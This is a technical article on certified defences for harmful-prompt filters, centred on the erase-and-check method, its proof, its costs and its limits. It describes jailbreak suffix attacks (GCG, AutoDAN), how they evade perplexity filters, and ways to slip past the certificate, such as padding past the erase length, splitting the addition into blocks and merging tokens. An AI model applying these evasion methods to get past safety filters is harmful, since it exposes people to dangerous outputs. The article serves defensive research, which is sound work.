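# Certified filtering of harmful prompts when an attacker inserts tokens

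## Harmful-prompt filters, added tokens and what a certificate promises

A harmful-prompt filter is a program that labels requests to a language model as harmful or safe. Developers also train the models to refuse dangerous requests, and the filter is a second check in case that training fails. AI companies now rely heavily on these filters. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the company paused the general release of its newest models after finding that its misuse classifiers, which are filters of this kind, fell short of what more capable models require.

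Filters make mistakes, and an attacker can search for them. One easy way is to leave the harmful request unchanged and add text around it until the filter labels the prompt harmless. Researchers can sometimes prove that this kind of attack will not change the label, but so far they can do this for few other kinds of attack.

### Tokens and base filters

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual vocabulary size in the tens of thousands. Harmful requests tend to be short. The 520 requests in AdvBench, the collection that most of this research uses, run from 8 to 33 tokens and average about 16.

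A base filter is a classifier that takes a text and returns a single label. The certified methods are built on a base filter and call it many times. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses two base filters. The first is Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, instructed to answer only "harmful" or "not harmful". The paper's code labels a text harmful unless it finds a phrase like "not harmful" in the reply. The second is DistilBERT, a much smaller and faster model, trained on 400 harmful and 400 safe requests.

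Without an attack, the Llama 2 filter flagged 92% of the AdvBench requests. The DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 requests that the researchers had held back from its training, but these were an easier test because they came from the same list as the training examples and read much like them.

### The suffix attack of 2023

People first got around refusals by hand, with role-play scenarios or instructions to begin the answer with an enthusiastic yes. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for a string of tokens to add after it. The search favours strings that make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun that way tends to go on and answer.

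The strings were mostly gibberish to a human reader, but on Vicuna, a small open model, the method elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial systems whose internals the researchers could not see. They succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2, and only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. Those models and success rates are long out of date, but the form of the attack has lasted better. Two years later, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, still treated GCG as the foundational example.

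Ben-Tov and colleagues offer an explanation for why a suffix can matter so much when the full request is still in the prompt. A chat system wraps each message in a fixed template, and the last few template tokens sit just before the reply. In tracing the flow of information inside the model, the researchers found that an effective suffix dominates what reaches those tokens. Suffixes that worked on many different requests dominated more strongly.

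That work concerns models that write answers, but the same sort of search also works on a filter, which only has to return a label. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to push their DistilBERT filter towards the label "safe". The filter caught every harmful test request when no tokens were added, but none when 12 were added.

### Three sets of attacks

Any proof about added tokens depends on which additions count. Here $P$ is the original request, $|P|$ is its length in tokens, $T$ is the vocabulary and $|T|$ is the number of tokens in it. The plus sign joins texts end to end, and $l$ is the largest number of tokens the attacker may add. Kumar and colleagues define three sets.

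In suffix mode the attacker puts a sequence $\alpha$ at the end:

$$\{P + \alpha \;:\; |\alpha| \le l\}$$

There are $|T|$ choices for each added token, so the size of this set grows as $|T|^l$.

In insertion mode the attacker splits the request at any point and puts one contiguous block into the gap:

$$\{P_1 + \alpha + P_2 \;:\; P_1 + P_2 = P,\; |\alpha| \le l\}$$

Letting the attacker choose where to insert the tokens multiplies the count by roughly the length of the request, to $|P|\,|T|^l$. If the attacker may insert $k$ separate blocks, each up to $l$ tokens long, the count becomes $(|P|\,|T|^l)^k$.

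In infusion mode the attacker scatters single tokens $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_m$ wherever they like:

$$\{P_1 + \tau_1 + P_2 + \dots + \tau_m + P_{m+1} \;:\; P_1 + \dots + P_{m+1} = P,\; m \le l\}$$

The size now grows as $\binom{|P|+l}{l}\,|T|^l$, where the binomial coefficient counts the ways to place $l$ new tokens among the old ones. Each set contains the one before it, because a suffix is a block inserted at the end, and inserting a block is one way of inserting tokens at arbitrary positions. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that needed infusion mode, but they included it in case somebody invents one.

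The obvious way to prove a filter safe against such a set would be to run it on every member. Three added tokens are enough to rule that out. Take a request of average length, 16 tokens, and a vocabulary of 30,000:

| Mode | Ways to place three tokens | Prompts with exactly three added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 1 | about 27 trillion |
| Insertion | 17 | about 460 trillion |
| Infusion | 969 | about 26,000 trillion |

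The DistilBERT filter takes around a hundredth of a second per text, so checking every prompt in the suffix row alone would take more than 8,000 years for a single request. Published suffix attacks commonly use 20 tokens, and the number of possible prompts at that length has 90 digits. Any proof therefore has to cover the whole set without checking each prompt individually.

### Why small changes are the wrong measure

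Much of the earlier work on attacks of this type dealt with image classifiers, where the attacker alters pixel values rather than inserting tokens. The changes are too small for a person to notice, but they change the classifier's label. Defenders therefore prove that the label stays the same as long as the altered image is within some short distance of the original.

In text, a changed token is always visible, as Alon and Kamfonas (2023) point out in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, following Zou and colleagues. More importantly, someone trying to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot has no reason to hide the change, because no person is checking the message. A 20-token suffix is longer than the average request it is attached to. Certificates for text existed before 2023, but they mostly assumed that the attacker would swap words for synonyms or make other minor edits,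 not add a long string of gibberish.

Counting added tokens fits this attacker better, but little limits how many tokens an attacker can add. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, observe that the only hard limit on the length of an attack is the model's context window, which is so large that it hardly constrains anyone. They would rather limit the attacker's computation, since GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more of it than a typical attack on an image classifier. So the defender picks the $l$ in the three sets, usually based on how much they can feasibly check, and an attacker can exceed it.

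### Defences that held until someone tried harder

An empirical defence is one that held against the attacks its designers tried. The history of perplexity filtering shows how much a defence's apparent success can depend on which attacks those were.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $t$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

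where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_i$ after seeing the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores very high, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity prompts looks like a natural answer to GCG.

Perplexity filtering stopped the attack at first. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any unattacked AdvBench request and tried GCG suffixes on five models. The filter caught every suffix on four of them and 99% on the fifth, and a version that scored the text in ten-token windows caught them all. However, filtering also rejected between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions. The researchers then attacked their own defence by making the search aim for low perplexity as well. Suffixes fluent enough to have some chance of passing the windowed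 filter mostly no longer worked. Jain and colleagues concluded that the defence held "with currently available optimizers".

Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in their test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like normal English.

The following month, Zhu and colleagues introduced AutoDAN, which builds a suffix one token at a time, as a language model does, and weighs readability at each step. Its suffixes on Vicuna had a perplexity of 12, while the median for real user prompts was 126. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on new requests from 96% to zero, but AutoDAN's stayed at 88%. The filter would have had to reject more than 90% of normal prompts to bring AutoDAN's rate below 60%. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024)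 describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks.

Other defences besides perplexity filtering have also failed against tailored attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored their attacks to each of 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success near zero.

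The filters that companies build for production also rest on empirical evidence, though the evidence is much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one on the user's input and one on the model's output, and lists GCG among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people spent over 1,700 hours trying to break a later version. Nobody found a single method that drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence, but only about what those attackers could do in that time. Participants in the bounty programme also failed to find such a method against an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

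### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof that the filter's decision holds for every attack in a defined set. In suffix mode, for a request $P$ and a length $d$, it proves that the filter labels $P + \alpha$ harmful for every suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens, regardless of how $\alpha$ was produced or whether it reads like English. Certified accuracy is the share of harmful requests for which the filter has such a proof.

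AutoDAN's suffixes were a new kind of attack for perplexity filters, but a suffix certificate already covers them if they are short enough. AutoDAN can need up to about 50 tokens to reach its full success rate, and a certificate for 20 tokens does not cover suffixes longer than that. Nor does it cover attacks that reword the request, since all three sets keep the original tokens in place and in order.

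### Why one direction is enough

A certificate for an image classifier usually has to guarantee the label whichever label it is, because an attacker might benefit from any mistake. Here the attacker wants harmful requests to look safe. Kumar and colleagues leave out the opposite attack, making a safe request look harmful, because it would get the user only a refusal. Their argument covers people who attack through their own prompts. It works less well for a third party who plants text in a document that somebody else's chatbot will process, and who might want that person's request refused, although such a refusal is a nuisance rather than a leak of dangerous information.

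The problem is much easier when only harmful requests need a proof of detection. A method can then flag a request on a single alarm, without needing a majority of its checks to agree. Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check procedure relies on this. It deletes tokens from the incoming text, runs the base filter on each shortened version, and flags the whole input if the filter labels any version harmful. Safe requests get no such proof, only a measured rate of false alarms, and each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

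## How erase-and-check works and why its guarantee holds

If a defender could remove the tokens an attacker had added, the base filter would judge only the original request, which it may well recognise as harmful. But the defender doesn't know which tokens were added, or whether any were. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 and presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024, therefore tries every deletion that could undo an attack up to a given size. If the attack is within that size, one of those deletions removes exactly the added tokens.

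### The suffix algorithm

Let $X$ be the text that arrives, let $n$ be its length in tokens, and write $X[1, j]$ for its first $j$ tokens. The defender picks the erase length $d$ in advance. In suffix mode the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the base filter on $X$. If the answer is "harmful", flag $X$ and stop.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder, $X[1, n-1]$. If the answer is "harmful", flag $X$ and stop.
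3. Keep going, deleting one more token from the end each time, until the filter answers "harmful" or $d$ tokens are gone.
4. If every answer was "safe", let $X$ through.

Suppose the original request is "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock", and the attacker has found that adding "velvet orbit thus" makes the base filter label the prompt "safe". Each word counts as one token, and $d = 5$. The filter's verdicts are invented for illustration.

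| Tokens deleted | Text that the filter checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock velvet orbit thus | safe |
| 1 | Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock velvet orbit | safe |
| 2 | Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock velvet | safe |
| 3 | Tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock | harmful |
| 4 | Tell me how to pick my neighbour's | not needed |
| 5 | Tell me how to pick my | not needed |

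Three deletions remove the whole suffix and leave the original request. The attacker can influence the verdict through the choice of suffix only until then.

The procedure works without determining how long the suffix was. Once the filter has flagged the original request as harmful, erasing too many tokens, as would have happened in the last two rows, cannot change the result.

### Prefixes, blocks in the middle and scattered tokens

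Deleting tokens from the end doesn't help if the attacker puts the gibberish at the front. Given "velvet orbit thus tell me how to pick my neighbour's lock", suffix mode would cut away the request and leave the gibberish in place.

Insertion mode therefore deletes every contiguous run of up to $d$ tokens, wherever it starts. Writing $X - X[s,t]$ for the text without tokens $s$ to $t$, the filter checks $X$ itself and

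$$E_{s,t} = X - X[s,t], \qquad 1 \le s \le n, \quad s \le t \le s+d-1,$$

with runs cut off at the end of the text. If the attacker sends "Tell me how to velvet orbit thus pick my neighbour's lock", deleting tokens 5 to 7 restores the request. A prefix is just a block that begins at token 1, so insertion mode covers it as well as suffixes.

Deleting a single run of tokens doesn't protect against an attacker who inserts two separate blocks, because one block remains. Kumar and colleagues handle this by deleting $k$ runs at once, each up to $d$ tokens long, in every possible combination. The limit applies to each block, so with two blocks and $d = 6$ the procedure can remove up to 12 tokens. The defender must choose both $k$ and $d$. An attacker who uses fewer than $k$ blocks is also covered, because the deleted runs can overlap or coincide.

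Infusion mode covers tokens inserted anywhere in the request, whether or not they form blocks. The procedure tries deleting each subset of at most $d$ tokens, so if the attacker has added $m \le d$ tokens, one of the subsets consists of exactly those tokens. Here $d$ limits the total number of added tokens. The number of versions to check rises so steeply from mode to mode that infusion mode is practical only for a much smaller $d$.

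### Theorem 1 and its proof

Write $f(X) = 1$ if the base filter labels a text harmful and $f(X) = 0$ if it labels the text safe. Let $\mathcal{E}_d(X)$ be the collection of texts that erase-and-check examines, which consists of $X$ and all its shortened versions in the chosen mode. The output of erase-and-check is then

$$g_d(X) = \max_{E \in \mathcal{E}_d(X)} f(E),$$

which equals 1 as soon as any one of the checks does.

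Now take a request $P$ and a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens. Deleting the last $|\alpha|$ tokens of $P + \alpha$ leaves $P$, so $P$ is one of the texts in $\mathcal{E}_d(P + \alpha)$. A maximum is at least as large as any of its members, and so

$$g_d(P + \alpha) \ge f(P).$$

If the filter catches the bare request, erase-and-check catches the attacked one. Averaging both sides over a set of harmful requests, or over a probability distribution $\mathcal{H}$ of them, gives what Kumar and colleagues call Theorem 1:

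$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}\left[g_d(P + \alpha)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{H}}\left[f(P)\right] \qquad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d.$$

The left side is the detection rate under attack, and the right side is the base filter's detection rate on clean harmful requests. The same argument works in the other modes because each mode's list of shortened versions includes $P$ whenever the attack is within the limit.

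This proof is short for one about neural networks because it assumes nothing about how the filter works. The filter $f$ could be a large language model, a list of banned words or a person reading each version. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows $d$, has a copy of the filter and uses any amount of computation. The attacker can also pick a different suffix for each request, since the inequality holds for every request separately before any averaging.

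The theorem gives a lower bound on the detection rate. The actual rate can be higher because the filter may miss $P$ itself but still flag one of the other versions that erase-and-check tests, and the bound doesn't count those cases.

### Filters that don't always give the same answer

The Llama 2 filter of Kumar and colleagues generates its answer by sampling tokens at random, so it can label the same text harmful on one run and safe on the next. $f(P)$ therefore has to be the probability that the filter labels $P$ harmful.

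Nearly the same argument works for a randomized filter. Suppose the filter labels $P$ harmful with probability $p$. When erase-and-check runs on $P + \alpha$, either an earlier check flags the input as harmful, or the procedure reaches $P$ and the filter flags it with probability $p$. The input is therefore flagged with probability at least $p$, so Theorem 1 holds with expected detection rates on both sides.

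This protects the defender less, though, because the guarantee covers only one submission. If a filter catches a request 92% of the time and the other checks do not raise that rate, an attacker who sends the same prompt ten times has a 57% chance of getting it through at least once, since $1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 0.57$. Resending the prompt does not help against a deterministic filter such as DistilBERT.

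A filter that catches 92% of harmful requests on average might always miss the same 8%, or it might miss each request 8% of the time. A repeat attacker would have far fewer requests to exploit in the first case.

### Computing the certificate

The right side of Theorem 1 doesn't involve an attack, so the defender can compute certified accuracy by running the base filter on a set of harmful requests with nothing added and counting how many it flags. This takes a second or two for the DistilBERT filter and its 120 test requests.

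The right side also does not contain the erase length $d$. Certified accuracy is the same whether $d$ is 5 or 30, and it is the same in suffix, insertion and infusion modes. Papers on certified defences usually plot certified accuracy against attack size, and accuracy falls as the attack grows. Kumar and colleagues left out this plot because all the bars would have had the same height.

Covering longer attacks doesn't lower certified accuracy, but it requires more checks and causes more false alarms on safe requests. Certified accuracy is therefore close to meaningless without those other figures. A filter that labelled every text harmful would have a certified accuracy of 100% at any erase length, but it would be unusable because it would also block every safe request.

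Because the guarantee does not depend on $d$, any improvement in the base filter's accuracy on clean harmful requests raises the certified accuracy by the same amount. A defender can therefore switch to a better filter without a new proof.

### What 92% and 100% were measured on

By Theorem 1, the clean detection rates from the previous section are also the certified accuracies. These are 92% with Llama 2 on the 520 AdvBench requests and 100% with DistilBERT on 120 held-out requests from the same list.

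Because Llama 2's answers vary, Kumar and colleagues ran the filter 60,000 times, each time on a request drawn at random from the 520, to estimate how often it flags them. They put the error at less than one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. The estimate applies only to these 520 requests, and more runs on them wouldn't show how often the filter flags others.

The instructions given to Llama 2 probably affect the figure too. They direct the model to answer "not harmful" whenever a request is unclear, or too short and incomplete. This is reasonable for a filter that checks many fragments of innocent requests, but it may also cause the model to miss harmful requests that are terse or vague.

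DistilBERT's 120 out of 120 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence, even if the test requests were independent of each other and of the training data. That independence is hard to believe because many AdvBench requests are nearly the same. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every request in AdvBench with every other. Over 45% were near-identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) counts several dozen AdvBench entries that essentially ask how to build a bomb.

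This matters because the requests were split into 400 for training and 120 for testing. If the split was random, the near-copy of a test request had a 77% chance of being in the training set (400 of the other 519 places). On Golchin and Wetter's figures, at least a third of the test requests would then have had a near-identical match in the training set, and about two thirds would have had a fairly similar one. The 100% result is therefore good evidence that DistilBERT learned to recognise AdvBench requests, but it shows little beyond that.

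Llama 2 had no such training, so the duplicates didn't reveal the answers to it in the same way. But because of the duplicates, the 520 requests amount to far fewer than 520 separate tests.

The wording of AdvBench also makes the test easier. Zou and colleagues wrote the requests for use in attacks, so they had no need for subtlety. Golchin and Wetter found the collection full of phrases such as "without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions", which people with something to hide rarely use. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of prompt collections, notes that safety-trained models refused nearly all of the requests on their own, and that the creators assigned the harm labels themselves and didn't report checking whether other people agreed. A text model can't carry out some of the requests, such as one asking for a music video.

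### How well newer filters do on unattacked requests

Llama 2 and DistilBERT are old models, and specialised guard models have since replaced them for detecting harmful prompts. The guard models' detection rates on unattacked harmful requests indicate the certified accuracy erase-and-check would have if built on them today.

The best systems detected 93% to 96% of plain harmful requests in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), with no significant difference between specialised guards and general-purpose models instructed to act as filters. The study tested 33 systems from 17 developers, and none of its three researchers works for a company that sells guards. Its test of incoming requests has 1,100 harmful examples, spread evenly over 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. Borderline cases were excluded, and two of the researchers approved every example.

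That is barely above Llama 2's 92%, but the newer test is much more varied than AdvBench, so the two figures don't show a lack of progress. The result on the newer test suggests that 100% certified accuracy would be hard to reproduce on requests from several sources.

Detection rates are much lower when requests are less blunt. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three collections and prepared three versions of each, from indirect to blunt. Language models and human annotators checked that the versions had the same intent. Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, then measured how many of the harmful requests it caught.

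| Guard model | Indirect wording | Direct wording | Blunt wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Each number in the table is also the certified accuracy that erase-and-check would have on that set of requests, with that guard and threshold. With Llama Guard 3, it would be 94% or 15%, depending only on how plainly the requests stated what people wanted. The proof holds in both cases. AdvBench requests are among the more plainly stated, so the figures for AdvBench are close to the best a filter can do.

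The table probably slightly overstates how well the filter would perform in practice. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on a single check would give more when the filter checks many versions of each prompt, and raising the threshold to compensate would mean catching fewer harmful requests.

*RealGuard* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on a broader pool of test sets, where Llama Guard 3 caught 63.4% of harmful requests and its successor, Llama Guard 4, caught 63.6%. So a newer guard won't necessarily raise the certificate.

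Better training might help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on requests in all three wordings, along with harmless requests that varied in the same way. The guard's detection rate rose from 24% to 89% on requests that the language model behind it would have answered.

### When the original request fails to reappear

The guarantee depends on the clean request, $P$, appearing unchanged among the texts that the filter checks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) identify this as the precondition to test when they audit erase-and-check. If no deletion produces exactly $P$, the certificate does not apply.

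An attacker can break the precondition by adding more than $d$ tokens. With $d = 20$ and a 21-token suffix, erasing as many tokens as the procedure allows still leaves $P$ plus one suffix token. The filter may well flag that, but it isn't guaranteed to. An attacker who knows $d$ could use a 32-token suffix, which would leave at least its first 12 tokens in all 21 versions that the filter checks, and 12 were enough to defeat DistilBERT. The attacker would need a suffix that makes the filter label all 21 versions "safe", which is harder to find than one that fools it once, but the theorem doesn't rule this out.

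The token count also depends on the tokenizer. The same AdvBench requests average 16.05 tokens with Llama's tokenizer and 15.45 with DistilBERT's. The gap could easily be larger for gibberish, so a suffix that an attacker built as 20 tokens for one model might be 25 tokens in the tokenizer that the defender uses for deleting. The limit of $d$ applies to the defender's count.

An attacker can also alter the request itself. If the attacker writes "p1ck" for "pick", erasing tokens won't restore the original word. The guarantee can still hold, because Theorem 1 applies to any text that the filter recognises as harmful. If the filter flags "Tell me how to p1ck my neighbour's lock" on its own, the misspelt version takes the place of $P$, and the guarantee covers every addition to it of up to $d$ tokens. If the filter doesn't flag it, the attacker doesn't need a suffix. Kumar and colleagues suggest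 future work on certificates that allow changes to $P$.

### Text that merges with the last token

The tokens of $P$ can also be missing from the input even when the attacker leaves every character of $P$ unchanged. The proof treats an attack as one sequence of tokens followed by another, but real attackers type characters, and the tokenizer then splits the whole string. It doesn't have to put a token boundary where $P$ ends.

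Suppose the attacker types "smith" directly after "lock", with no space, and follows it with gibberish. If the tokenizer has "locksmith" as a single token, erasing tokens in suffix mode eventually leaves "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's locksmith", and the next erasure leaves "Tell me how to pick my neighbour's". The original prompt $P$, which ends in "lock", is never checked, however large $d$ is, so the inequality $g_d(P + \alpha) \ge f(P)$ no longer follows.

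Kumar and colleagues discuss a related case, in which an attacker in insertion mode places the added block inside a token of $P$ and splits it, say between "neigh" and "bour's". This does no harm, because their procedure removes the block and turns the remaining tokens back into text before passing it to the filter, so the two pieces form "neighbour's" again.

That answer works when the attack splits a token of the request, but not when part of the request and part of the addition merge into one token. Erase-and-check deletes whole tokens, so it can only keep or remove both parts together. In insertion mode this can happen at both edges of the block. Kumar and colleagues don't address merging, so this problem is an inference from their definitions and not a published result.

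Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that a single extra space between a prompt and its suffix can produce a very different division into tokens. In their experiments on Llama 3 with a perplexity filter, an attack succeeded 88% of the time when they made sure the model received the tokens they had optimised, and 9.3% of the time when they did not. The same mismatch between typed text and intended tokens arises here, although their concern was making attacks work rather than certifying defences.

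Merging probably doesn't matter much for detection in practice. Most tokenizers rarely merge across a space, so the attacker has to attach the addition directly to a word, which usually changes the word for the language model as well. For example, adding "smith" to "lock" turns a request about picking a neighbour's lock into a different request about picking a neighbour's locksmith. Sometimes the meaning survives, as when the attacker adds only an "s" and the request becomes one about "locks". A reasonable filter would flag that version too, but the guarantee then depends on how the filter classifies a text that the measurement of certified accuracy did not include.

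A defender could close the gap by deleting characters instead of tokens. If the attacker adds at most $c$ characters after $P$, deleting up to $c$ characters one at a time from the end must at some point leave exactly the string $P$. The proof then doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so it doesn't matter whose tokens are counted. The same change works for insertions.

If erase-and-check erased characters instead of tokens, its guarantee would be stated in characters, making it harder to compare with attacks measured in tokens. An English token averages about four characters, so covering a typical 20-token suffix would take around 80 checks instead of 20, and an attacker who favoured long tokens could exceed 80 characters with fewer than 20 tokens. Many of the extra versions of the prompt would also end mid-word, and the filter would have to handle those without raising false alarms.

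## How the cost grows with the amount of inserted text covered

The certified accuracy of erase-and-check is the same for every erase length $d$, so a defender would like to make $d$ very large. But a larger $d$ requires running the base filter more times, and Kumar and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation.

The counts below are maximums because the procedure stops at the first alarm. Most prompts are safe, and a safe prompt needs all the calls unless it causes a false alarm, so the maximum is also the usual number of calls.

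### Counting the filter calls

If an attacker adds 20 tokens to a 16-token request, the filter receives $n = 36$ tokens, and $d = 20$ is just enough to cover the attack.

In suffix mode, the filter checks the full text and one shorter version for each of the $d$ deletions, so it makes $d + 1$ calls, or 21 when $d = 20$. Covering one more inserted token adds one call, regardless of the prompt's length.

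In insertion mode the procedure deletes every run of up to $d$ tokens. A run of $L$ tokens can start in $n - L + 1$ places, so the number of calls, including the one on the full text, is

$$1 + \sum_{L=1}^{d} (n - L + 1) = 1 + nd - \frac{d(d-1)}{2}.$$

The term $nd$ pairs every starting point with every length, and the subtraction removes runs that would go past the end of the text. In the example this gives $1 + 720 - 190 = 531$ calls. The number of calls now also depends on the length of the prompt. For a prompt much longer than $d$, doubling either the prompt length or $d$ roughly doubles the number of calls.

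With $k$ separate blocks, the procedure has to combine every choice of the first run with every choice of the second, and so on. Each extra block multiplies the count by up to $nd$, so the total is of order $(nd)^k$. Two blocks in the example give $530^2 = 280{,}900$ combinations. Many of these leave the same text, because the two runs overlap or swap places, so a program that skipped repeats would have fewer than 67,000 versions to check. In a long prompt, overlaps are rare, so skipping repeats saves only about half the checks.

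For scattered tokens the procedure deletes every subset of up to $d$ tokens:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}$$

When $n$ is much larger than $d$, the number of calls is close to $n^d/d!$. The erase length $d$ is now in the exponent, and each further token of coverage multiplies the number of calls by roughly $n/d$. The example needs about 54.8 billion calls, which is four fifths of all subsets of 36 tokens.

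| Additions covered, with $d = 20$ | Calls for $n = 36$ | Calls for $n = 2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 21 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 531 | 39,811 |
| Two blocks, counting repeats | about 281,000 | about 1.6 billion |
| Scattered tokens | about 55 billion | about $4 \times 10^{47}$ |

Covering even three scattered tokens in a 2,000-token prompt takes about 1.33 billion calls.

The number of calls erase-and-check makes grows linearly for suffix attacks. It grows exponentially in infusion mode, and in insertion mode as the number of blocks increases. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), which proposes a rival defence against suffix attacks, describes erase-and-check as requiring exponential computation, which is inaccurate for the attacks the paper is about.

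### Measured running times

Kumar and colleagues timed the procedure on safe prompts with nothing added, using one NVIDIA A100 GPU. With DistilBERT as the filter, insertion mode took an average of 0.28 seconds per prompt at $d = 10$ and 0.30 seconds at both $d = 20$ and $d = 30$. Infusion mode took 0.32 seconds at $d = 2$, 4.59 seconds at $d = 4$ and 28.11 seconds at $d = 6$.

The insertion times level off beyond ten tokens only because the safe prompts were short. They averaged about 14 tokens with DistilBERT's tokenizer, and the longest had 30. A 14-token prompt contains 105 contiguous runs, and the filter already tries deleting 95 of them at $d = 10$, so raising $d$ further adds at most 10 more.

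Dividing the times by the number of checks for a prompt of average length gives about 3 milliseconds per check. At that rate, the 36-token example would take about a second and a half in insertion mode and more than five years in infusion mode. A 2,000-token prompt would take two minutes in insertion mode and 46 days to cover three scattered tokens. Long prompts would actually take longer than these estimates, because each check would also have to process more text.

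Prompts of a few hundred tokens are common, even among attacks. In the collection of public jailbreak prompts that Pratap and colleagues used for their audit, a typical prompt is about 396 tokens long. A prompt of that length needs about 7,700 calls in insertion mode with $d = 20$, which takes over 20 seconds.

Llama 2 was much slower than DistilBERT, which ran up to 20 times as fast in suffix mode and up to 40 times as fast in insertion mode. This suggests that Llama 2 needed around ten seconds for a prompt of a dozen or so words. Kumar and colleagues therefore stopped at $d = 12$ for one inserted block and $d = 3$ for scattered tokens, and they cut the number of test prompts to 200 and 100, respectively. Another reason for the limits on $d$ was that the filter raised more false alarms as the number of checks grew. The 92% certificate for Llama 2 holds at any erase length in theory, but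 for attacks other than suffixes there is no evidence that the filter remains usable beyond those limits.

Tests with two inserted blocks of up to 6 tokens each used just 30 safe prompts. Running time rose much faster than for one block because two blocks require many more calls. By the formulas, a 14-token prompt needs 70 calls for one block of up to 6 tokens and nearly 4,800 for two, counting repeats.

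A defender with more processors can run the checks in parallel, because none depends on the result of another. This shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to computation, which, together with its refusal rate, limited where the company could deploy it. If a base filter used 1% as much computation as the main model uses on a prompt, suffix mode would add 21% in the 36-token example and insertion mode would add 531%.

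So it isn't surprising that no company appears to have announced a product that runs erase-and-check. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the method but lists no deployment.

### Additions longer than the erase length

The erase length is a weak bound because an attacker can exceed it so cheaply. If the attacker adds $l$ tokens to a request of $|P|$ tokens, a defender who wants to cover the attack has to raise $d$ to $l$, and the prompt itself has also grown to $|P| + l$ tokens. Putting both into the formula for one block gives

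$$1 + |P|\,l + \frac{l(l+1)}{2}$$

calls. The defender's work therefore grows with the square of the attacker's addition. For a 16-token request:

| Tokens added | Calls to cover a suffix | Calls to cover one block anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 531 |
| 50 | 51 | 2,076 |
| 200 | 201 | 23,301 |
| 2,000 | 2,001 | 2,033,001 |

Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 words, a small part of what current models accept in one message. People often paste documents of that length into chatbots, so a defender can't treat length alone as a sign of an attack.

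The attacker can produce a longer addition without a longer search. They could take a short suffix that already fools the base filter and put $d$ or more tokens of ordinary text after it, so that every deletion in suffix mode falls on this filler. The filler might spoil the suffix's effect on some versions, so the attacker would have to try a few fillers, but they are easy to write. Splitting the addition into more blocks than the defender allowed for also works. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* warns that very long or multi-part prompts might get around the certified range.

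Making $d$ a share of the prompt doesn't solve this. Pratap and colleagues ran suffix mode with erase lengths of 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt. If the share is $m$, the deletions reach back to the original request only when

$$l \le \frac{m}{1-m}\,|P|.$$

At 50%, this covers a suffix no longer than the request itself. At 10%, a 16-token request has protection against a single added token.

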